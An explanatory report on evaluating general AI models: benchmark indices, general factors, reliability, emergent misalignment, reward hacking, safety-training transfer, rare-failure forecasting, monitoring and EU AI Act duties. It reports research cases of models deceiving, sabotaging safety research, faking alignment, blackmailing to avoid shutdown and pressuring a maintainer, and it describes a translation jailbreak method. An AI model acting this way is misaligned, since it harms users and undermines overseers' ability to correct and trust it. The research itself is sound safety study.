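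Hobbhahn and colleagues checked whether the ranking holds when the data change. Their reported results imply that leaving out any one benchmark reverses the order of only 18 to 23 of the 528 pairs formed by the 33 models, and leaving out two reverses 31 to 53. The ranking is therefore fairly stable, but a model near the line, such as Mistral Large, could still move across it.

The paper describes the exercise as a proof of concept with known failures. DeepSeek-R1 came third from last because it kept running out of space before giving an answer. Other results also look wrong, such as a small Llama 2 model's score of 73% on the hardest mathematics problems, well above GPT-4o's. The paper also warns that nobody has fully shown what the first component means, and that the result is only as general as the benchmarks and models behind it. It recommends updating the benchmarks, thresholds and test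 instructions every six months.

Developers may also want their models to score badly, because a low score could exempt them from legal duties. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect developers' concern for their reputation to deter most of this, since customers see the same benchmark results. They would also let the authority's own result override the developer's if the authority got much better performance with the same method.

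### The Epoch Capabilities Index

According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, benchmarks stop being useful for comparing the best models within one to three years, because those models get nearly everything right. Its Epoch Capabilities Index addresses this by combining many benchmarks into one long scale. The version described in Epoch AI's overview combines 41.

The index assumes that a model's expected result on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

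expected result = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply results rise with capability. When C equals D, the model should get 50%. Epoch estimates all these numbers together from published results. It can compare an old benchmark with a new one because some models have been tested on both. A model gets a higher C if it does well on harder benchmarks.

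The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the scale has no maximum. In 2025, GPT-5 nano, at about 139, scored 8% on the research-level mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, while a version of GPT-5 mini, at about 142, scored 19%. In theory, a 10-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. When Epoch launched the index, a 5-point gain roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon, a measure of how long a task AI models can complete, published by the research organisation METR.

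Capability estimates are less certain when a model scores near the top of a benchmark. *A benchmark is a sensor* gives an example from the hardest tier of FrontierMath. A simple version of its method estimates capability, C, at 161.6 ± 0.75 for a model that scores 50%, and at 176 ± 4 for one that scores 95%. The curve's steepness at a score p is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and about 0.05 at 95%, so the same small error in the score produces an error in C about five times as large. The exact curves depend on simplified assumptions, but the effect applies to any benchmark on which the best models score close to 100%.

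Epoch names other weaknesses. Developers can choose to report only flattering results, which Epoch counters with its own tests and independent leaderboards. They can also train towards particular benchmarks, and Epoch sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. A model needs only four benchmark results to get a score, and existing scores can shift slightly when Epoch adds new data. Highly specialised models may score low despite being excellent in their field. Google DeepMind funded the paper behind the method and its researchers helped to write it, although the index itself belongs to Epoch. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes its work as "just an early attempt" at stitching benchmarks together.

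### Whether one ability explains the scores

Both the Epoch index and the method of Hobbhahn and colleagues reduce a model to a single number, which makes sense if one general ability lies behind most results. *AI Cartography* (2026) describes two extreme positions. One, implied by a leaderboard that treats every benchmark as a separate skill, is that results on different benchmarks are unrelated. The other is that a single general ability explains everything benchmarks have in common, and the rest is noise.

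Models that rank high on one benchmark tend to rank high on others. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 means that their orders are unrelated. The correlation was almost as high between benchmarks in different categories (0.68) as between benchmarks in the same category (0.79).

Other studies have used factor analysis, a relative of principal component analysis, and also found one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *AGC-Bench* (2026), which tested 83 models on six kinds of creative work, reports 81.5%, a figure that barely changed when story-writing was left out. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90% for 19 models on five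 benchmarks. In people, the general factor that psychologists call g typically explains 40% to 60%.

These percentages are hard to compare, because they depend on the number of benchmarks. If k benchmarks all correlate with one another at r, the first component explains a share of

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

The first principal component explains 25% of the variance across four completely unrelated benchmarks, and 50% across two. The 69% that Hobbhahn and colleagues found with four benchmarks corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.59, and the 90% for five benchmarks corresponds to about 0.88. Both correlations are well above zero, but the second indicates much stronger agreement between benchmarks.

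Studies also disagree on how many factors there are. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a study of 29 models that found three, which its researchers named language modelling, comprehension and reasoning. Another study found a general factor that explained 65.6% of the variation, plus one for reading, writing and specialist knowledge. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explained almost 70%, but up to three were larger than random data would produce, and the main results use three.

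The choice of models explains some of this disagreement. A set that includes both old and new models will show high correlations because the new ones are better at nearly everything, as Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* notes about its own data. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* found a correlation of 0.04 between HumanEval and MMLU-Pro, while the published results of Hobbhahn and colleagues, for a different set of models, give about 0.7. Even in that second set, the leading models had different strengths. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for third in programming, but among the nine models that reached the GPT-4o line it came eighth in mathematics.

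The choice of benchmarks also affects the measured gap between models. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* describes how the testing firm Artificial Analysis changed its index around the release of GPT-6 Astra. At first Claude Fable 5.1 led Astra by 66 points to 61. Four days later the firm added new tests and dropped GPQA Diamond, which had become too easy, and the lead shrank to 57 against 55. Three days after that, it added tests of terminal use and workflow automation, where Astra is stronger, and the two models tied at 53. GPQA Diamond was also one of the four benchmarks that Hobbhahn and colleagues used in 2025, which supports their advice to update the set often.

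A single factor may also show only that the benchmarks are similar. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* interprets its 75% figure partly as a sign of a flaw in current testing, because many benchmarks may measure the same thing.

Even a strong common factor need not reflect a single ability inside the models. Results would rise together even if the underlying skills were separate, because larger models trained on more data improve at many things at once and developers work on the popular benchmarks together. In the study of 29 models, for example, the comprehension factor had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. The training experiments in the previous section are better evidence of whether the skills are separate, because they changed one thing at a time. Mathematics training made a Qwen model better at programming but worse at using software tools, which would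 be odd if both depended on one ability.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what remains in benchmark scores after removing the dominant dimension, general capability. It finds a pattern of strengths and weaknesses typical of Anthropic's Claude models, jokingly named "Claudiness". So a single score is a reasonable way to rank models overall, but it hides differences that matter to someone choosing a model for a particular job or to a regulator worried about a particular ability.

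### Being right every time

A model can be able to do a task and still sometimes fail at it. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) measures how often this happens on easy questions. It has 544 questions in groups of four close variants. One shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word.

The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. They solved every group when one success in several attempts was enough. When they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and all variants, their scores averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. The weakest of the 18 models scored about 80 percentage points lower under the strict standard than under the lenient one.

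If a model is right with probability r on each independent attempt, it is right on all N attempts with probability r^N, so its score inevitably falls when every attempt must be correct. At r = 97% and N = 4, that probability is 89%. A company that uses a model for thousands of routine tasks will therefore see errors regularly, even from a model with a near-perfect benchmark result.

The other measures mostly miss consistency. One model might always answer the same half of the questions correctly, while another has an even chance on every question. Both average 50%, so ADeLe and the Epoch index would treat them alike. But over four attempts, the first model is right all four times on half of the questions, and the second on about 6%. The Act's test is whether a model can "competently" perform a wide range of tasks, and it is debatable whether a level at which the model fails half the time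 counts as competent.

The exam exaggerates how often models fail at simple tasks. At least one of five leading models had to get each original question wrong within four attempts, and reviewers kept only questions on which a failure would look absurd. Kelly and colleagues chose the questions to find weak spots, so the results do not estimate how often a typical user encounters an error.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less there than on text. Visual processing is one of the ten abilities that Burden and colleagues left out of their test, so a model could pass on all four abilities they included and still have this weakness. The exam is also a problem for a difficulty scale based on human performance. Most people can answer its questions, so the questions would sit near the bottom of such a scale, yet models that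 solve much harder problems still get some of them wrong.

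## When training in one area changes behaviour in others

The tests in the previous section measure capability, or what a model can do. Buyers and regulators also care about propensity, or what a model tends to do. Fine-tuning changes both, and the changes can appear in situations unrelated to the training. Retraining a credit scorer on bad data produces bad credit scores, but fine-tuning a general model on bad data may also change how it behaves in conversations about health, money or history.

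### Insecure code and harmful answers

The best-known case comes from *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025). The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with Python code and the assistant's code contained a security flaw that the user had not requested and the assistant did not mention. They then asked the model about other things, such as how to make money quickly. Many answers were normal, but the model also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). This spread of harmful behaviour from narrow training to unrelated situations is called emergent misalignment.

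The effect did not appear when the researchers fine-tuned the model on secure code, so fine-tuning on code does not cause it by itself. It also did not appear when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for educational purposes. The effect seems to depend on the assistant harming the user without saying so. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in a Qwen model built for programming.

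The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions asked. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the well-known 20% figure comes from eight questions that the original researchers picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On the 48 questions those researchers had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. The effect itself is real. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o, misalignment rose on all six of their tests, including by 23.1 percentage points on deception and 13.4 on general alignment.

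The effect also occurs with training data other than code. At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They wrote correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to the questions in each field and fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on each set of answers. Both kinds of wrong answer caused misalignment, while correct answers did not. For example, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to get money fast. The subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than the obviously wrong ones, although a person checking the data would be less likely to catch them.

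The OpenAI team got the same effect by training o3-mini, a reasoning model, with reinforcement learning and a grader that rewarded wrong answers. The model received only a score, with no examples of bad behaviour to copy.

### Why a narrow habit spreads

One explanation is that during pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters, because predicting the next word of internet text requires imitating villains, con artists and satirists as well as helpful experts. Fine-tuning on examples with undisclosed flaws would then strengthen the model's tendency to imitate the kind of character who would write them, including that character's other behaviour.

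An invented calculation shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose a model can answer as a well-meaning assistant or as a malicious one, with odds of 999 to 1 in favour of the first. The malicious one would slip a flaw into the code half the time, and the well-meaning one 5% of the time. By Bayes' rule, each flawed example multiplies the odds of the malicious character by 0.5/0.05, or 10, so three examples make the two about equally likely. If the user asks for flawed code to teach a class, both characters would supply it. The ratio is then close to 1 and the odds barely move, which fits the educational control. (Training adjusts weights and does not literally apply Bayes' rule.)

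Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found evidence for this account inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into patterns called features, to look for features that became more active after the bad fine-tuning. They identified ten that most strongly controlled the misalignment. The strongest responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activity produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activity suppressed such answers. This is better evidence than a correlation because changing the feature changed the behaviour.

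Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, did similar work on four open-weight models. They searched a million web documents for the sources of the relevant features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports extracting the misaligned persona from a model before any bad fine-tuning.

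In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo (2026) explains why training a model to misbehave in one field can make it misbehave in others. The researchers could confine the misbehaviour to one field only by adding a special penalty to the training. Without the penalty, training produces general misalignment, which fits the training data better and is less easily disturbed.

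Other researchers think the idea of a persona is misleading. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how close each of 822 test questions was to the average training example in the model's internal representation before fine-tuning. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, questions closer to that average tended to get more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. The correlation was about −0.07 in the original models. Instructing a model to play an evil character produced no such pattern, which suggests that fine-tuning does something other than make the model switch characters.

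Turning advice in the training data into code, and code into advice, without changing the meaning was enough to cut the misalignment rate by 52.5% on average. But the results depend on an AI judge whose ratings had a correlation of only about 0.6 with human ratings.

The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest, because pretraining could supply the harmful behaviour while distance from the training data determines which questions bring it out. Li and colleagues' account is more useful in practice because it gives a forecast before fine-tuning starts. However, the forecast requires access to the model's internal activity, which a firm fine-tuning through an API usually lacks.

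### Remedies, and what they leave behind

Emergent misalignment can be easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI cut their misaligned GPT-4o's misalignment score to 0.1% by fine-tuning it on about 120 examples of secure code. Correct health advice worked almost as well, although it came from a different field. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found a similarly quick recovery and traced most of it to a difference in response length between its datasets. After the researchers removed that difference, the models again cycled repeatedly between misalignment and recovery.

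Another remedy is to stop training sooner. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open-weight models on insecure code and on secure code, twice each with different random starting points. Only two models became clearly misaligned both times, and three others did so once. The misalignment came late, when the models had already learned most of the coding task. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping before it appeared would have kept at least 90% of the coding skill.

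Stopping early worked badly for models trained to give reckless medical advice. All 12 became misaligned, and none could keep 90% of the skill without becoming misaligned, because giving patients dangerous advice is already close to what the alignment test measures. Stopping early also requires access to intermediate versions of the model, which OpenAI's fine-tuning service did not provide. Schreiber and Goldstein instead slowed the training of GPT-4o, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment.

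More troublingly, Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations can pass the standard tests and still be misaligned. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. But when the researchers altered the requests to resemble the training data, a model trained on 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. Further training on up to 10,000 good conversations did not remove this hidden problem. A developer who doesn't know which bad examples got into the data therefore doesn't know which situations to test.

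These datasets are artificial, and ordinary data is usually much cleaner. In the OpenAI experiments, wrong answers had to make up about a quarter of the health data, or three-quarters of the code, before misalignment showed on standard tests. Fine-tuning on natural, human-written data caused broad misalignment only when the model had become slightly incoherent or was slightly misaligned to begin with. Checking the data helps, but Wang and colleagues at OpenAI point out that incorrect data can look innocuous, so it may pass a safety screen and still shift a model's behaviour.

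### Reward hacking

Developers would rarely train a model on insecure code deliberately, but they do reward models for passing automatic checks. These checks have loopholes, so ordinary training can lead to reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing the task, for example by ending a program before the tests can run.

In November 2025 Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues). The researchers described loopholes to a model, either in its instructions or in training documents. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from the company's real training, where the loopholes worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious actors and pretended to share its developers' aims.

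*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* lists three remedies that worked in Anthropic's study: preventing the cheating, using more varied safety training, and "inoculation prompting", which means telling the model during training that exploiting the loophole is acceptable in this case. With inoculation prompting, the model still cheats, but the misconduct doesn't spread. This fits the persona account, since a well-meaning assistant might exploit a loophole if told it could.

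Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) had no access to Anthropic's models or training tasks, so in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* they rebuilt the experiment at the UK's AI Security Institute with four open-weight models and public tasks. When the instructions described the loopholes, all four models learned to cheat in most runs, but they misbehaved inconsistently in other settings. One test put the model in charge of a trading desk, where it could expand its own programme by framing a colleague for breaking the rules. A small Olmo model did so in 65% of trials after one training run and 39% after another. These results are weaker evidence than they look, because that model had also drifted towards misalignment in a control run without loopholes.

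Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, got a clearer result with Meta's Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion weights. They trained it on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, which it could pass only by cheating, and trained a control model on a version with the loopholes closed. Models that learned to cheat without an inoculation prompt became more misaligned. Those trained with one also cheated, but scored about the same on misalignment as models that never cheated.

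Jose and Stastny then tried to inoculate a model in advance by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find weaknesses. Afterwards the model described reward hacking favourably, even under hostile questioning. But when it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. At least for this one model and this amount of text, the model's stated attitude was a poor guide to how it would behave after more training.

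In other experiments, misbehaviour spread less or not at all. The OpenAI team trained models to cheat on real coding problems and found more deception and sabotage of oversight, but none of the broad malice that training on wrong advice had caused. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports no misaligned behaviour, but its models rarely managed to cheat, so there was little cheating to generalise from.

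A small amount of cheating in the training data can affect a model's behaviour in other areas. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa and Khan, 2026) found that when 1% of the fine-tuning examples showed reward hacking, the behaviour resurfaced during later reinforcement learning and spread beyond the original field. Developers often fine-tune one model on another's answers, so cheating could pass between models.

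### Training on principles

Good behaviour can spread too, which developers want from safety training because they cannot train a model on every situation. Useful skills also transfer, for example from maths to programming, but in different patterns from conduct, so researchers have to test the two separately.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic dealt with a failure in its Claude 4 models. In fictional tests where they worked as agents, the models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers first fine-tuned a model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant declined similar temptations, but this cut the misalignment rate only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

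The best data looked much less like the test. It was a set of chats in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives a careful answer in line with Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave. Training on 3 million tokens of these chats produced the same improvement as training on about 85 million tokens of transcripts modelled on the test. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, the rate went back up to 19%.

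Another drawback of training on situations close to the test was that it improved the test result more than the behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which received such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model. The effects of the advice data carried over better to unfamiliar situations, although Kutasov and colleagues ran most of the experiments on Anthropic's small and medium-sized models and do not fully know why the method works.

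OpenAI's main study in this area, *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (June 2026), has stronger controls. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations in which it was rewarded for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and caution. They compared this model with one trained on the usual data alone, using the same amount of computing. The model trained on the mixed data did better on 44 of 53 independent tests of safety and conduct, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of comparisons, 30 of the gains and three of the losses were statistically significant.

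To check whether the gains came only from overlap between the training and the tests, the researchers ran a version of the training that used only health conversations. The resulting model did better on 17 of 19 tests outside health. On impossible programming tasks, which a model can pass only by cheating, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. The gains disappeared when the researchers kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, so the improvement came from rewarding good conduct rather than from the topics.

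The same fine-tuning can also have different effects depending on what a model learned earlier. In an Anthropic experiment, researchers trained models on documents that attributed certain cheese preferences to different values, then gave the models identical fine-tuning on cheese preferences. Each model extended the preferences to art, transport and politics in line with the values in its own documents. A firm that fine-tunes someone else's model therefore cannot predict the outcome from its own data alone.

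Training on documents does not always work, however. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) proposed training models on large numbers of stories about well-behaved AI. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the idea on a model about the size of its o4-mini, using 230,000 documents. A second model was trained on stories about AI that misbehaved, and a third on neither. On multiple-choice questions close to the stories, the first model did best and the second worst. In realistic chats the first two models performed similarly, and in agent tests neither differed reliably from the third.

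Anthropic's constitution documents, by contrast, kept their effect through later reinforcement learning. Differences between the studies could explain this. Anthropic's documents described principles and Claude's character as well as events, and its later training included tasks that rewarded harmless behaviour. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the stories.

### New languages and agent work

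Safety training can also fail to carry over to situations where a developer would expect it to work. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all of its training on harmless behaviour consisted of ordinary chats without tools. Kutasov and colleagues think this was the main reason the models misbehaved as agents, because without safety training for that setting they fell back on what pretraining had taught them about how an AI in a dramatic story behaves. In one sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the scenario named the AI Claude than when it used another name, so some of the good behaviour seems to have been tied to the Claude character.

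A small change to the training chats made the models improve faster on the agent tests. The researchers added descriptions of software tools, which were never useful for the user's request, and longer, more varied background instructions.

These failures occur in models from more than one company and outside fictional tests. Anthropic (2026) ran simulations to look for this sort of misconduct in models from six developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It also describes a real incident in which a volunteer who maintains a software library rejected a contribution from an autonomous agent, and the agent published an article attacking him to pressure him into changing his mind.

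A similar gap appears between languages. In 2023 Yong, Menghini and Bach, in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, translated harmful English requests into languages with little training text, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. GPT-4 complied with 79% of the requests in at least one of these languages, but with fewer than 1% in English. Its general knowledge had carried over to the other languages better than its refusals had. The 79% figure is a poor guide to current models, because developers have since had years to add multilingual safety data. Some of the test scenarios that Jose and Stastny used in 2026 are in Hindi, Telugu and Pashto, so testers still check languages separately.

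Capability tests predict one another better than alignment tests do. In Epoch AI's data, the median correlation between capability benchmarks was 0.73. In a similar calculation for alignment tests, using OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5, Jagadeesh and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.107. The sets of models differ, and noisy tests would lower the second figure. Still, a good result on one alignment test gives little assurance about others, so a developer needs many tests.

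### What larger scale predicts

Developers can forecast some things about a large model well before they train it. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that a model's average loss at predicting the next token falls along a smooth curve as training compute grows. Each tenfold increase in compute cut the loss by a little over a tenth. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes predicting GPT-4's final loss from models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of its compute.

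The loss is an average over all kinds of text, so it does not show when a particular skill will appear. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected skills that small models seemed to lack and larger ones had. They called these skills emergent because nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller models. In the GPT-3 family, for example, accuracy on simple arithmetic stayed near zero until the model reached 13 billion weights, and then improved sharply.

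Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the jumps came largely from how researchers scored the tests. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if every token is right. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a correct answer is p^10.

| Chance that each token is right | Chance that the whole answer is right |
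|---|---|
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The first column rises steadily, while the second seems to rise suddenly. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit on the arithmetic tasks, the improvement in GPT-3 models looked smooth.

The point about measurement is right, but it solves only part of the forecasting problem. A bank that wants correct sums, or a regulator worried about a dangerous procedure, cares whether the whole answer is right, and models can still go from almost never getting it right to usually getting it right within one generation. Partial credit gives early warning only if someone has already chosen the skill to test and worked out how to score it in parts.

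The Epoch index has the same difficulty. Its S-shaped curve predicts how fast a benchmark score will rise once some models have begun to succeed. While every model scores zero, the data show only that the benchmark is well above their capability, and scores could start to rise in one year or in five. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning make extrapolation even harder, because they improve some skills more than others without a larger pretraining run.

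Small models are also a risky guide to how larger ones will behave. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments with insecure code, larger models became more misaligned (a correlation of 0.67), and only models above 200 billion weights consistently became misaligned. A developer that first tried the data on a small model would probably have seen nothing wrong. But smaller models can become misaligned too. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI cite work in which a model with 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers 40% of the time, and Li and colleagues found misalignment in several models of 14 to 32 billion weights. The size at which misalignment appears depends on the training data, so a developer has to test the full-sized model after fine-tuning it.

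## What testing and supervision can establish when a system has no fixed task

Good test results can prove a great deal about a task-specific system, but they prove less about a general one, even when the developer tests the finished model at full size and after all fine-tuning. A general system can pass thousands of tests and still fail many times in use, and far more often if people use it in ways the testers did not foresee.

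### Why a credit scorer is easy to test

The lender in the first section learned a lot from testing its scorer on 10,000 held-back loans. The test had a clear target, because each borrower either repaid or did not. The inputs were bounded, since every application had the same fields and next year's applicants would mostly resemble last year's. The scorer also gives the same file the same score every time, so anyone who reran the test would get the same 11% error.

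What counts as a good output from a general model is often a matter of judgement. Two competent people may disagree about whether a summary is good or whether medical advice is too cautious. Many developers use AI judges instead of human ones, but these don't always agree with people either.

A system with no fixed task has no clear limit on its inputs. Users can type anything in any language and continue a conversation for hours, and an agent also takes in whatever web pages and files it encounters. Testers can sample only a tiny fraction of these inputs, and differences between them that look irrelevant can change how the system behaves. Some of the models that Dubiński and colleagues trained on insecure code passed the standard tests but misbehaved when requests resembled the training data.

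Repeating a test may not give the same result. A language model usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so the same question can get a good answer one time and a bad one the next. The developer may also have updated the model between tests or added a tool to the product. Testers can freeze the version and settings, but then the result holds only for those.

### What 10,000 clean tests leave open

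Suppose a tester runs n independent tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the result cannot rule out with 95% confidence:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000 uses. If people then use the model 100 million times, the perfect test result is compatible with up to 30,000 failures. The real number may be much lower, or even zero, but these tests cannot show that. Lowering the bound to one expected failure in 100 million uses would take about 300 million clean tests.

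The same 10,000 tests could be enough for a lender that handles 20,000 applications a year, since they would imply at most about six failures a year. Part of the problem is therefore scale, but general models reach that scale largely because their generality lets one model serve millions of people with different jobs to do.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. A developer might reach 10,000 tests by rewording 500 questions in 20 ways each. If the model treats every version of a question alike, the developer has in effect run only 500 tests. The bound then rises to 0.6%, and 100 million uses could include 600,000 failures.

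The weakest assumption in estimating failures from tests is that the tests resemble real use. Suppose a model is used 100 million times, and testing puts the upper bound on failures at 30,000. If 1% of those uses are of a kind nobody thought to test, such as an unusual combination of tools, the tests give no information about them. In the worst case the model fails on all one million, and the bound rises to about 1.03 million. More tests of the familiar kind would lower the 30,000 but not the million.

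The worst case is unlikely, but some users look for failures. Someone who finds a request that gets past a model's safeguards can repeat and share it, so use after release can shift towards the model's weak points.

### Forecasting rare failures

A test that records only pass or fail discards information about how close the model came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses that information to forecast failures too rare to appear in a small test. For each test question, it estimates the probability that the model will produce the harmful behaviour. If the harmful output is a specific text, a developer can calculate this probability from the model's token probabilities, even when it is one in a billion.

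Most questions carry almost no risk, so the forecast depends on the few riskiest. Jones and colleagues found that if p is the highest probability in a sample, −ln(−ln p) rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of questions. A developer can fit the line to a small sample and extend it to forecast the highest probability in a larger one.

In a made-up example, the riskiest of 100 questions has a −ln p of 20, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a −ln p of 14. A straight line then means that −ln p is multiplied by 0.7 with every tenfold increase in questions.

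| Number of questions | −ln p for the riskiest | Chance of a harmful answer to it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 20 | 1 in 485 million |
| 1,000 (tested) | 14 | 1 in 1.2 million |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 9.8 | 1 in 18,000 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 6.9 | 1 in 950 |
| 1 million (forecast) | 4.8 | 1 in 120 |

An ordinary test with those 1,000 questions would almost certainly have found nothing wrong. The forecast is that a million questions would probably include one that produces a harmful answer fairly often.

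Jones and colleagues' forecasts of behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis held up for as many as a thousand times more questions than they had tested. Going from 10,000 tests to 100 million uses would mean extrapolating by a factor of 10,000, ten times further. Like the 3/n rule, the method requires test questions that come from the same population as the real ones. Testers also have to specify a behaviour before they can forecast it.

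### Testing for dangerous abilities

Developers also test whether a model can do particular dangerous things. They set a capability threshold in advance and commit to stronger safeguards if the model reaches it. In a METR template for such policies, the example threshold for cyber offence is the ability to carry out cyberattacks of a given sophistication autonomously. These tests have some of the advantages of testing a credit scorer, because the target is specific and testers can usually agree on whether an attack worked.

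One success in a test shows that a model has an ability, but a failure might mean either that the model lacks it or that the testers gave it too little time, the wrong tools or a poor prompt. Drawing out a model's full ability in a test is called elicitation, and weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is.

An appendix to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models requires companies that sign it to draw out a model's capabilities in testing with methods at least as good as the state of the art, according to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. The methods must match the resources of likely misusers and the model's expected use. Companies can give the model more computing time, add tools or fine-tune it for the test. The institute also found that in 2025 at least one developer reported results for chemical and biological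 tests by whether any of five attempts succeeded.

Tests for misuse should count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, since an attacker can keep trying. Kelly and colleagues used the opposite standard for everyday reliability, requiring the model to be right every time. A developer of a general model needs both measurements, because occasional success at one task may make the model dangerous, while occasional failure at another may make it useless for that task.

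Threshold tests cover only the dangers that someone has listed, and they measure what a system can do more than what it tends to do. They also take time and skill. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said in October 2026 that the best models had become harder to evaluate. She also said that competition could lead companies to release products they had not tested enough.

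### Monitoring after release

Monitoring a model after release avoids the sampling problem because it covers what people actually do with the model. But rare failures are hard to pick out from ordinary use. If 30,000 of 100 million uses are failures, an automatic monitor that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of normal uses will flag 27,000 real failures and about a million harmless conversations, so fewer than 3% of its flags will be genuine.

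Running a second, independent check of the same quality on the flagged conversations would raise the share that are real failures to about 70%, but it would miss another 2,700 failures. Developers can therefore make monitoring workable, but they have to accept some mixture of missed failures and wasted effort. Some harms cannot be undone by the time a monitor finds them, and a developer cannot monitor copies of an open-weight model that people run on their own machines.

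### The duties on models with systemic risk

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on providers of models with systemic risk. The legal text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, has four parts. Providers must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from developing, selling or using it
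- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack

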